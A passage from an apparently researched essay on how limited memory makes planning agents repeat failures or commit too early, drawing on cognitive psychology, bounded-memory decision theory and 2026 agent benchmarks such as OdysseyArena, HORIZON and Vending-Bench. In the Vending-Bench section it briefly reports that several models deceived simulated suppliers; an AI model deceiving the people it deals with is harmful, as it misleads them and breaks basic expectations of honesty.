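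Atwood and Polson's model is less rigid, since familiarity only makes a return less likely. According to the model, people go in circles when an earlier state no longer seems familiar enough to put them off. *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, 1977) extended the model and its assumptions about memory to puzzles about ferrying two groups across a river in a small boat. Across four versions of the puzzle, each with a different story, people needed about the same number of legal moves, but the number of illegal moves varied widely. The extended model accounted for both results.

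Familiarity can also lead a planner back to a dead end. Howes and Payne had people search mazes five levels deep, choosing between two words at each level. Everyone found the target, and nobody searched the same wrong branch more than a handful of times. Howes and Payne's first model of this behaviour gave each word a single score based on how often and how recently the model had chosen it. On the first trial, the model did well by avoiding words with high scores. On later trials it favoured them, because words on the correct path should have gained high scores. But choosing a wrong word raised its score too. Once the model began to favour a wrong word, each visit raised the score further, and the model could repeat the error for ever.

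Howes and Payne's second model estimated frequency and recency separately, so it could distinguish a word it had just tried from one that had led to the target on an earlier trial. When it returned to the start without finding the target, it began a new search. It always recovered from its mistakes, even when they made its memory unreliable, but after the first trial its performance varied much more than people's. So people can avoid long loops without a perfect record, as long as they can tell a recent failure from an old success. An agent may not be able to make that distinction from a summary that mentions its action but omits the result.

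VanLehn (1988) says in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* that how people backtrack depends mostly on the memory available for storing earlier states, and that writing on scratch paper can make more of those states available.

### When redoing the work is cheaper

Some repetition is rational. Russell gives the reason for keeping old positions as speed, because a program that remembers a position doesn't have to generate it again. That benefit can be set against the cost of remembering. A planner should keep a record only if

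p × R > H,

where *p* is the chance of needing the record, *R* is the cost of redoing the work without it, and *H* is the cost of holding it. Van den Berg and Ma's rule for storing a visual item has the same form.

Suppose an agent has just run a failed experiment and has 100 steps left. Keeping a 20-token note about the failure adds 2,000 tokens of reading over those steps. If the agent forgets the failure and repeats the experiment halfway through, it adds 5,000 tokens to the history, and rereading them over the remaining 50 steps adds 250,000 tokens. The note therefore reduces expected reading if the chance of a repeat without it is above 0.8 per cent. Keeping the full 5,000-token output of the original experiment would add 500,000 tokens, twice as much as redoing the experiment, even if the agent is certain to need it. These figures count all tokens equally and ignore any time limit,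 but they show why an agent might sensibly discard the output and keep the conclusion.

Old records can also interfere with current goals, as leftover memories of old goals do in a model that Altmann and Trafton tested on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. If something similar happens in an agent, *H* is larger than reading the records alone would make it.

The value of *p* depends on the planner's habits. A record of a failure is useful only if the planner would otherwise be inclined to repeat it, so the failures most worth recording are the ones it is most likely to repeat. A record helps the planner that favours nine wrong routes more than one that usually picks the right route.

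An agent that follows the rule will still repeat some experiments. If it discards 200 notes, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being needed, it will repeat one experiment on average. Using the figures above, it saves 400,000 tokens of reading and uses 250,000 on the repeat. A single repeated dead end is therefore weak evidence of a badly designed memory. But a harness that simply drops the oldest text doesn't make this comparison, so it also discards notes on the failures the agent is most likely to retry.

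### Predictions for agents

If forgetting causes repetition, an agent should return to dead ends more often when it works on the same tasks with a smaller context budget. Extra room should make no difference once the budget can hold all the failures that matter, but repeats should rise quickly as the budget shrinks below that point. They should rise most on tasks where the agent strongly prefers a wrong approach. Comparing hard tasks with easy ones would be a poor test, because hard tasks both fill the budget sooner and contain more dead ends.

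The count should also cover more than identical actions, because an agent may return to a dead end with a slightly different command. Sharon points out that different sequences of reasoning steps can lead to the same underlying state, which makes duplicates hard to detect. But repeating an identical action may be sensible, such as when an agent checks again whether a server has come back online.

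If an agent returns to dead ends because it has lost the record of them, restoring that record should stop the repeats. In the earlier example of the online shop, adding the line "timeout change fails, transaction key missing" to the agent's context should stop it from lengthening the timeout again, while adding an irrelevant line of the same length should not. If the agent still lengthens the timeout with the relevant line in its context, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

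Jeffries and colleagues blamed illegal moves in the river-crossing puzzle mainly on limited mental resources. In *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, Knowles and Delaney (2005) penalized some participants for breaking the puzzle's main rule by making them rate ten words, shown for three seconds each. They made fewer illegal moves, although the puzzle required no less memory. The improvement lasted after the penalty ended and carried over to other problems. Knowles and Delaney concluded that the penalty mainly made people more careful. An agent might likewise return to a dead end because it fails to check a record it already has.

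Repeats should also cluster after memory loss. Under truncation, an agent should mostly repeat steps that have dropped out of its context. Under compression, it should start repeating itself soon after a summary replaces its history. In the ten-route example, suppose the planner loses its whole record after trying five different routes without success. If it picks at random, its sixth try has an even chance of being a repeat. If it follows a strict ranking, it will retry the same five routes in the same order. Compression usually happens late in a run, when an agent is more likely to be stuck anyway, so a fair comparison is with agents at the same step of the same task whose history is intact.

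## Why would a planner with limited memory commit too early?

A planner that forgets its failures tends to repeat them. But limited memory can also make a planner stick with a plan after new evidence counts against it. Economists have shown that some of this persistence can be the best use of a small memory, both for someone who can't store all the evidence and for someone who has forgotten why they started.

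### Two hypotheses and four memory states

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a bug is in the payment code or the database. Each test it runs points to the right one 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An agent that counted the results would eventually be almost certain. This one can keep only a single note, chosen from four:

1. surely the database
2. probably the database
3. probably the payment code
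4. surely the payment code

After each test, the agent reads its note, looks at the new result and writes the next note. If it has to answer, it gives the location recorded in its current note.

The obvious rule is to move up one note when a test points to the payment code, move down one when it points to the database, and stay put if there is nowhere further to go. Suppose the bug really is in the payment code, and let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of time that the agent spends with each note. In the long run, it must move up from each note as often as it comes back down, so

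0.7 p₁ = 0.3 p₂

0.7 p₂ = 0.3 p₃

0.7 p₃ = 0.3 p₄.

Each share is therefore 7/3 times the one before, which gives shares of 4.7, 10.9, 25.3 and 59.1 per cent. The agent is right whenever it holds note 3 or 4, so it is right 84.5 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that an agent holding note 1 or note 4 ignores most results that contradict it, and acts on them only with probability *g*. The balance equations become

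0.7 *g* p₁ = 0.3 p₂

0.7 p₂ = 0.3 p₃

0.7 p₃ = 0.3 *g* p₄.

Multiplying them together gives p₄ = (7/3)³ p₁, or about 12.7 p₁, whatever the value of *g*. But p₂ and p₃ shrink as *g* does. When *g* is close to zero, the agent spends nearly all its time at the two ends, so it is right about 12.7 times for every time it is wrong, or 92.7 per cent of the time.

If both locations were equally likely at the start, an agent is right 92.7 per cent of the time when it holds an end note and 70 per cent of the time when it holds a middle note. These figures are the same for every *g* above zero, so the agent gains accuracy by spending more of its time holding end notes.

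An agent that never leaves the ends does much worse, because it keeps whichever end note it reaches first. For the last row of the table, we assume that it is equally likely to start with note 2 or note 3.

| Chance of acting on contrary evidence at an end | Right in the long run | Average number of tests to get from the wrong end to the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 27 |
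| 0.01 | 92.6% | 234 |
| 0 | 75.3% | never gets there |

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the lowest long-run error that any memory with *m* states can achieve. When the two hypotheses are equally likely and each signal is right with probability ρ, their formula reduces to

lowest error = 1 / (1 + (ρ/(1 − ρ))ᵐ⁻¹).

With four memory states and signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, the error rate cannot fall below 7.3 per cent, so no rule can be right more than 92.7 per cent of the time. In general no rule reaches the limit, and the rules that come close need some randomness. The agent in the example has no room to count contrary results, so it uses chance to delay changing its mind. With three states the limit is 84.5 per cent, the same as the obvious rule achieves with four, so being slow to change its mind helps the agent here as much as one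 extra memory state would.

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2003) added a deadline that the decision-maker can't foresee. After each signal, the process may end, and the decision-maker must then choose. If the chance of this is small enough and the memory has at least three states, the best policy is to leave the extreme memory states very rarely, but much more often than the process ends. The decision-maker therefore seems to ignore evidence over any short stretch, but will almost certainly change its mind if it is wrong and the process lasts long enough.

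The policy suits only long jobs. After 20 tests, the agent that always acts on contrary evidence is right about 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for an agent with *g* at 0.01, which needs more than 150 tests to catch up.

### From stickiness to confirmation bias

Wilson's decision-maker favours evidence for what it already believes. In one of her examples, two people have four memory states each. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both receive a low signal followed by two high ones. The person in state 2 drops to state 1 and will probably ignore the high signals. The person in state 3 drops to state 2, then climbs to state 4. Each is now more convinced of what they thought at the start. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime, and nearly all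 became surer of their original view.

The order of the evidence matters too, although *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) points out that it should make no difference to an agent without limits. Wilson proved that early signals have too much influence in short sequences and recent signals have too much in long ones. A single signal can also move beliefs too far. One test result that moves the agent from note 2 to note 3 changes the odds on the payment code from 7 to 3 against to 7 to 3 in favour, which would normally take two results.

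When signals vary in strength, the best policy in Wilson's model ignores all but the strongest signal on each side. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studied problems with more than two possible answers and found that a decision-maker with few memory states may also do best by ignoring some answers entirely. This can hold even if all the answers are equally likely at the start, provided that the signals are noisy or there are many answers. Jehiel and Steiner, in *On Second Thoughts*, derive confirmation bias from a different model. Their decision-maker takes in information until it reaches its cognitive limit, then either decides or starts again from nothing. Its choices show confirmation bias even when it follows the best rule for doing this.

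These decision-makers don't choose what evidence they receive, whereas an agent usually chooses its next test. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that the best evidence to seek also tends to support the favoured hypothesis, and that seeking it needs very little memory. Their proof uses quantum probability, in which different sources of evidence need not have a joint probability distribution. The lack of a joint distribution is hard to defend for software tests, because an agent can log their results side by side.

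A language model has room for far more than four notes. It could avoid the problem by writing "payment code 14, database 6", which takes about ten tokens. The finite-memory argument applies to agents mainly when the evidence is too varied to reduce to a tally, or when a summary replaces the evidence with a verdict, such as "the fault is in the payment code", even though the agent has room for the tally.

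### Money already spent as evidence

The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing with a project because of what it has already cost. Past costs can't be recovered either way, so only future costs and benefits should count. Baliga and Ely (2011) argue in *Mnemonomics* that past costs become relevant when the investor has forgotten what the project is worth.

Their model has two stages. The investor learns a project's value, X, and the cost of starting it, c₁, and decides whether to start. Later, the investor learns the cost of finishing it, c₂, and decides whether to finish. An investor who remembers X should finish if

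c₂ ≤ X,

and c₁ plays no part. An investor who remembers only c₁ should finish if

c₂ ≤ E[X | started at cost c₁],

where the right-hand side is the average value of the projects that the investor would have started at that cost. A higher starting cost makes a sensible investor choosier, so it is a sign that the project looked good. Baliga and Ely call the resulting tendency to finish expensive projects the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding when they knew it would be unprofitable.

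High past costs can also give the investor a reason to stop. If projects that are expensive to start tend to be expensive to run, a large c₁ suggests that the project has a lower value. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect. Which of the two effects is stronger depends on the kinds of project the investor faces.

An experiment tested the theory on 100 business students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with each amount equally likely and independent of the others. When deciding whether to start a project, students saw two numbers, with the project's value highlighted. They made the starting decisions for all 20 projects before making any finishing decisions. When a project came up again, they saw the two numbers and the starting cost, but no highlight. They still knew the value if both numbers were 12, but if one was 7 and the other 12,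 they had to remember which had been highlighted. After 20 projects, few could remember.

Nobody should pay 6 to start a project worth 7, because even the lower finishing cost would only let them break even. A student who had paid 6 could therefore infer that the project was worth 12, and should pay 10 to finish it. A student who had paid 1 could infer nothing about the project's value and should not pay 10, because the project was worth only 9.5 on average. The table shows how often students finished when finishing cost 10.

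| What the student could see | Had paid 1 | Had paid 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The project was worth 12 | 90% | 58% |
| The project was worth 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

Students who knew the value were less likely to finish if they had paid more, the reverse of the sunk cost fallacy. Paying more made them slightly more likely to finish when they had to rely on memory. The difference between the two effects is 41 percentage points, far too large to put down to chance.

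However, about four-fifths of that swing comes from the disappearance of the pro-rata bias, and the remaining 9-point rise could easily be chance. Among students who had always finished projects they knew to be worth 12, Baliga and Ely found that the rate rose from 32 to 50 per cent, which is borderline by the usual statistical standard. Students who secretly remembered the values could have produced the same pattern, since the projects that cost 6 to start were mostly the valuable ones. But Baliga and Ely found no correlation between finishing decisions and the hidden information.

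The theory predicts no bias when people know the value, so the first row of the table counts against a simple reading of the theory. Baliga and Ely suggest that people carry general habits about past costs and switch between them when memory fails, and say that this needs more experiments. The second row is also far from the ideal of finishing none of the projects in the left column and all of those in the right. By that standard, students with restricted memory paid too little attention to what they had spent.

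An agent could make the same inference from a summary. If the summary records 40 steps spent rewriting the payment code but not the reason, the agent may assume there was a good one. The inference is weaker than in the experiment, because Baliga and Ely's investors knew the starting cost before they agreed to pay it. An agent seldom knows in advance how many steps a rewrite will take, so 40 steps might mean that the reasons for it were strong or that it was going badly.

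### Plans as a way to avoid reconsidering everything

Sticking to a decision also saves the effort of making it again. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent designed around this idea. The agent's current plan focuses its reasoning on how to carry that plan out, and a filter discards conflicting options before the agent spends time weighing them. Because the plan may be based on wrong information, a second mechanism specifies when the agent should consider a conflicting option anyway.

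Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer screen and brings a replacement picture tube. If Rosie finds that somebody has turned the contrast down, she should reconsider, since turning it up is far easier than fitting a new tube. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, a long comparison might show that repair is slightly better, but she would have achieved more by fitting the new one and moving on to the next job. So a well-designed agent can pass over a better option. Stricter conditions for reopening a plan waste less thought but miss more good alternatives, so the designer can't avoid both kinds of error.

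*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared the two tendencies in a simulated grid where targets worth points appeared and vanished. Bold agents carried out their plans without reconsidering them, while cautious agents reconsidered often. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they spent less time planning, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast. A code repository may hardly change while an agent works on it, but the agent's knowledge of it changes quickly at the start, which is a reason to be cautious early in a run and bold later.

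Besides saving thinking time, committing to a plan saves memory, because the agent can keep the decision and discard the comparison behind it. But an agent that has discarded its reasons can't tell when they stop applying. A note such as "rewriting the retry code because the log shows duplicate requests; stop if they continue after the fix" takes about 20 tokens and keeps the plan, the reason and the condition for dropping it.

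### Rational and premature commitment

Commitment is premature if it loses reward that the same memory, used differently, could have earned. Otherwise it is rational. In the four-note example, the agent that almost never leaves the ends is right 92.7 per cent of the time, and the one that never leaves is right 75.3 per cent of the time. Only the second has committed prematurely, although nobody could tell the two apart by watching them over a few dozen tests. The length of the job also matters, because the first agent would be committing prematurely if it had to answer after 20 tests.

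Committing early can look impulsive but be the best choice for a planner that would soon forget what it learned by waiting. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom showed which arm at the top held the reward, and the reward shrank with every step. At each step, an agent had a fixed chance of losing each sighting of the object from memory, and they trained it to act as well as possible given that chance. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and went straight to the correct arm. With a 40 per cent chance of loss, it collected more sightings before leaving. With a 70 per cent chance, it went back to check when it seemed to have forgotten. With no memory at all, it picked an arm at random without looking, because looking would have taken time and it would have forgotten what it saw before it could use it.

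A practical way to test whether a language-model agent commits too early is to keep its context budget the same and change how the agent uses it. For example, an experimenter could require every summary to list the explanations that the evidence hasn't ruled out. If the agent then solves more tasks with the same number of tokens, its earlier commitments were premature. If no such change helps, those commitments may have been the best it could make within that budget.

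### Predictions about commitment

If a shortage of memory causes early commitment, more usable memory should reduce it. In the bug example, an agent with four notes reaches an end after one or two more results in one direction than in the other, while an agent with ten notes needs four or five more. The first end reached is the right one 75.3 per cent of the time with four notes and 97.6 per cent with ten. If a larger context budget increases an agent's effective capacity, and not just the size of its window, the agent should likewise settle later on the same task and give up a wrong explanation after less contrary evidence.

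Less memory may not always lead to earlier commitment. Zhu and colleagues' agents looked more when their memory was moderately bad, and stopped looking only when they had no memory. Taking away a little context might therefore make a well-adapted agent check more before it commits. An agent that commits earlier as its context budget shrinks, even when another look would be worthwhile, is performing worse than the theory allows.

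The order in which evidence arrives should matter more when an agent's memory is short. An experimenter could give an agent the same ten test results in two different orders and compare its conclusions. With all ten in view, the order should make little difference. If a summary replaces the first five, the agent should lean toward the side those five favoured, especially if the summary gives a verdict without saying how many results supported it. If the first five are truncated instead, the agent should lean toward the side the later results favour, unless it has restated its early conclusion in text that remains in memory.

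Baliga and Ely's argument implies that past effort will influence an agent most when the agent has no record of why it started the work. Suppose two summaries describe the same half-finished rewrite, one recording 5 steps of work and the other 40, without giving the reason for it. If the agent treats effort as evidence of good reasons, it should be more likely to continue when the summary records 40 steps. Adding the original reason to both summaries should make this difference in likelihood smaller, but adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length should not.

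*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) offers some evidence about how a model behaves when it has the whole record in view. The study gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test in which a manager funds one of two divisions, learns how it has done and then divides another $20 million between them. On average, the model gave a failing division $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original study did the reverse, giving most to failing divisions that they had chosen. Baliga and Ely's theory predicts no bias for an investor who has forgotten nothing. The model showed no bias towards its own earlier choices, but its small bias against them is too consistent to be chance.

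But o4-mini could also escalate its commitment to a failing division without any loss of memory. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials. When the model was prompted to act as an executive whose career and savings depended on the failing division, it gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average. An experiment on memory therefore has to keep constant the agent's role and its conversations with other agents.

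Agents can also get stuck on a plan when their long histories are still fully available to them. If an agent can access and use all the evidence against its plan but still commits as early as an agent that has lost that evidence, forgetting isn't the cause.

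## How many failures of long-running agents involve memory?

Two studies from 2026 reached very different results. One found memory problems in 57 per cent of the failed runs it examined, while the other's figures work out to between 11 and 15 per cent. The studies tested different models on different tasks and defined memory problems differently. Neither shows how many of the failed runs would have succeeded with better memory.

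### Forty-seven failed runs

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces four simulated environments whose rules an agent has to discover by acting. In one, the agent must switch on every light, but each light responds only when certain others are on or off. The other three involve trading shares whose prices follow hidden factors, running a power grid whose wind and solar output follows hidden cycles, and installing software packages that conflict with one another. Each environment has 30 tasks, with a limit of 200 steps in the lights environment and 120 in the others.

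More than 15 models attempted every task four times. The best overall, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in 44 per cent of runs with the lights, compared with 82 per cent for people, and in 66 per cent with the packages, compared with 78 per cent for people. On the power grid it did slightly better than people, succeeding in 30 per cent of runs compared with their 25 per cent.

Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and labelled what went wrong in each. They found limited exploration in 38, memory problems in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in 2, an average of 1.7 labels per run. At least 18 runs had both an exploration problem and a memory problem, since 38 and 27 add up to 65, which is 18 more than the number of runs.

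Limited exploration is similar to premature commitment. Suppose light 3 works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that switches on light 2 and finds that light 3 now works may conclude that only light 2 matters and never test light 1.

In this study, a memory problem means that the agent gathered the relevant information but later failed to retrieve or prioritize it. In the lights and packages tasks, every past action and result stayed in context, so memory failures there reflect limited effective capacity, not lost text. But the harness deleted the model's reasoning from earlier steps, so if Gemini worked out a rule at step 30, it had to work it out again from the raw results at step 31. The same model might have had fewer memory problems with a harness that kept its conclusions.

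The repeated actions are weaker evidence of forgetting. Xu and colleagues measured how often each model immediately repeated an action in the same state without making progress, and models that did this more solved fewer tasks. An agent that repeats its last action still has the result of that action in its context, so lost text can't explain the repetition. The measure also doesn't count returning to a failed action 50 steps later, which limited memory should cause.

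When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini the hidden rules, its success rate on the lights task rose from 44 to 100 per cent. They conclude that models are bad at discovering rules. But an agent that already has the rules needs to remember much less about its experiments, so a memory problem could also explain the result.

In the package environment, they also varied how much history the agent could see. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded for Gemini and for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model from OpenAI.

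| Recent turns visible | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| 150 | 70.0 | 19.2 |
| 200 | 65.8 | 18.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a history of 50 turns holds too little information and one of 200 turns is too long to reason over. The second claim is doubtful because runs in this environment stop after 120 steps. Histories of 150 and 200 turns should both cover the whole run, so the four-point gap between Gemini's scores at those lengths is presumably chance. Gemini scored seven points higher with 100 turns than with 150, but that gap is not much bigger, and only runs that lasted beyond step 100 could have contributed to it. The smaller model's score halved between 100 turns and 50, which is better evidence that a very short history hurts performance.

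### Making the same tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, present HORIZON, a set of tasks that they lengthened in controlled ways. The tasks involve websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. To lengthen a task, they either inserted steps that no solution could skip, such as a permission check, or joined several short tasks together. They define a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions than that.

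GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, usually with a sharp drop at some point. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93 per cent of the time on the shortest tasks, and 41, 26 and 7 per cent of the time on progressively longer ones.

A fall like this can happen without a memory problem. An agent with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each step right will finish 60 per cent of ten-step tasks and 21 per cent of 30-step tasks. With the robot arms, the agent wrote its whole plan before anything moved, so it had no earlier steps to forget.

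A language model labelled the failed runs using seven categories, two of which concern memory. "Memory limitation" covers information that has dropped out of the context window, or that a summary or retrieval has left out. "Catastrophic forgetting" mostly covers instructions that are still in the context window but the agent has stopped following, though the full definition also includes some that have dropped out. The other five categories are planning errors, misunderstood instructions, trouble with the environment, false assumptions, and early mistakes that build up.

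To check the labels, two experts independently classified the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree on 30 per cent of runs by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed on 73 per cent. The model's labels matched one expert's with a kappa of 0.84, which is closer than the experts matched each other, so the labels may reflect that expert's habits. Forty runs are also too few to check the rarer categories.

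Planning errors were the most common label for both models, at 65 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47 per cent of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and only 2 per cent of Claude's, or 11 per cent of all failures. Adding catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions, which the breakdown by model groups with it, brings the total to 15 per cent. So memory in either sense accounts for somewhere between 11 and 15 per cent. (A chart elsewhere in the study puts the same group at 27.5 per cent, which the figures for the two models can't produce.)

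Wang and colleagues allow a run to have several labels, but their published shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they seem to have counted each failure only under its main cause. Xu and colleagues counted every problem they saw. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two studies.

The HORIZON study claims that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer, with planning and memory failures coming to dominate. Its published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by length, so they can't confirm this. Memory limitation accounted for 25 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures with operating-system commands, 11 per cent on websites and none with databases. Long chains of commands may put more demand on memory, but these domains also differ in many other ways. Catastrophic forgetting, which Wang and colleagues call a dominant bottleneck, accounted for at most 3 per cent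 of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5 per cent of Claude's.

### Longer tasks, newer models

The models in both studies date from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if an agent should succeed at it half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

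METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The main result of its November report is that models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research and development (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Judgment is still a weakness. METR's staff found none of the tests useful when models had to design new tests of AI, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

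The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

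A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 12 hours or keeps track of 12 hours of history. METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to somebody who knows what they have already tried. An agent could get better at this by remembering its failed attempts or by making fewer of them, and the time horizon doesn't show which of these improved.

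### A simulated year in business

Some tests require long runs however capable the agent is. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles late deliveries and refunds. In each run, the agent exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages and writes 60 to 100 million tokens, many times what any context window holds. It has tools for notes and reminders.

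| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, but *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which describes the first version of the test, found that every model failed in some runs. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into loops from which they rarely recovered.

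The balance is a poor measure of memory because the best models also get good prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than its predecessor, but worse bargaining could explain that without any difference in memory.

Newer models still struggle in real markets. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business can easily lose money in its first three days for reasons unrelated to memory.

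### Why counting can't settle the cause

Petersson found no clear link between when a run failed and when its context window filled up, and took this as a sign that memory limits weren't to blame. The finding is evidence against the idea that agents collapse as soon as text starts to disappear, but it doesn't rule out other memory failures. Losing the record of an order matters only when the delivery is due, which may be weeks later in the simulation, and an agent can also lose track of text that is still in the window.

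Labels have a similar weakness, because whoever assigns them already knows that the run failed and has to guess why. In two of the HORIZON study's worked examples, an agent has to report the total of a cancelled order and also visit a page of video games. Both times, the agent reads the total, $365.42, leaves for the other page and returns to the orders without having reported the total. Wang and colleagues label one example as a build-up of early mistakes and explain the other as a loss from working memory, but either explanation would fit both.

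A run can also fail for several reasons. In the OdysseyArena count, at most 9 of the 47 failures involved a memory problem but no exploration problem. If any one problem was enough to make a run fail, perfect memory would have prevented at most those 9 failures. If a run failed only because all its problems occurred together, perfect memory would have prevented all 27 failures that involved a memory problem. It might also have prevented others, since an agent may explore badly because it has lost track of what it has tested.

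Differences in task difficulty can also make compression appear to cause failures, because hard tasks fill the context budget sooner. If easy tasks end before any compression and fail 10 per cent of the time, while hard tasks run long enough for compression and fail 80 per cent of the time, runs with compression will fail eight times as often as runs without it, even if compression does no harm.

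Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that spent most of 24 hours repeatedly searching for a way to market a phone app. It made 1,129 tool calls, read 320.7 million tokens (about 284,000 per call), and gained five users and no revenue. A count of its repeated searches wouldn't show whether the agent had forgotten which ones failed or had remembered and had no better idea.

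### Continuing from the same point

Comparing the same task with a short and a long history avoids some of these problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study in which web agents succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10 per cent of the time when the task was set within a longer history. The information they needed was still in their context, so this is another case of context rot. It doesn't show what happens when an agent loses a particular memory.

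To test whether a missing memory causes an agent's mistakes, an experimenter has to stop a run partway and save both the state of the task and the text the agent can see. Some copies of the agent then continue with a given memory, such as the result of a failed test, and others continue without it. Everything else has to match, including the files on disk, the steps remaining and the total length of the text. If the copies without the memory repeat the test more often, the missing memory caused the extra repetitions, even if the run was already going badly.

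One pair of continuations proves little, because a model's choices are partly random. If losing the memory raised the chance of a repeat from 15 to 30 per cent, an experimenter would need about 120 continuations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The continuations should come from many different runs, since a single saved point might be unusual.

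This works better for some tasks than others. A live website may change between one continuation and the next, and a real customer can receive an email for the first time only once. Xu and colleagues fixed every random element of their tasks in advance, so the lights respond identically in every copy. In ordinary use, the natural time to make the copies is just before the harness compresses the history, when the full record and its replacement both exist.

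## Do agents repeat themselves when their history is cut?

Most tested agents repeat themselves more when part of their history is summarized or cut. They also repeat themselves when they can see their whole history, so forgetting can explain only some of the repetition. Experiments from 2026 separate forgetting from other causes fairly well, because researchers could delete a single record from an agent's context and see what the agent did next.

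### Loops in a coding environment

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) say that an agent loops only when it repeats a tool call from the same run with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. Differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't matter.

In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an online server that the agent hasn't visited, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. It repeated the search twice without marking the server, so it got the same answer both times. Later it marked the server and moved on.

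Most of the tests use Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. When the history passes a threshold, the harness keeps the instructions and the six most recent messages, and replaces everything in between with a summary that the same model writes. The model is instructed to include exact values, results and the actions already taken.

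| What the agent could see | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% |
| Compression at 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Compression at 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Compression at 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 65.3% |

The loop rate rises as the budget shrinks, as we would expect if agents repeat themselves because they lack memory. The biggest jump is between the full history and the 8,192-token budget, probably because a full history averages about 24,000 tokens, so even that budget removes most of a typical run. The success rate also fell, from 31.7 per cent with the full history to 25.1 per cent with compression at 4,096 tokens and 20.0 per cent at 2,048.

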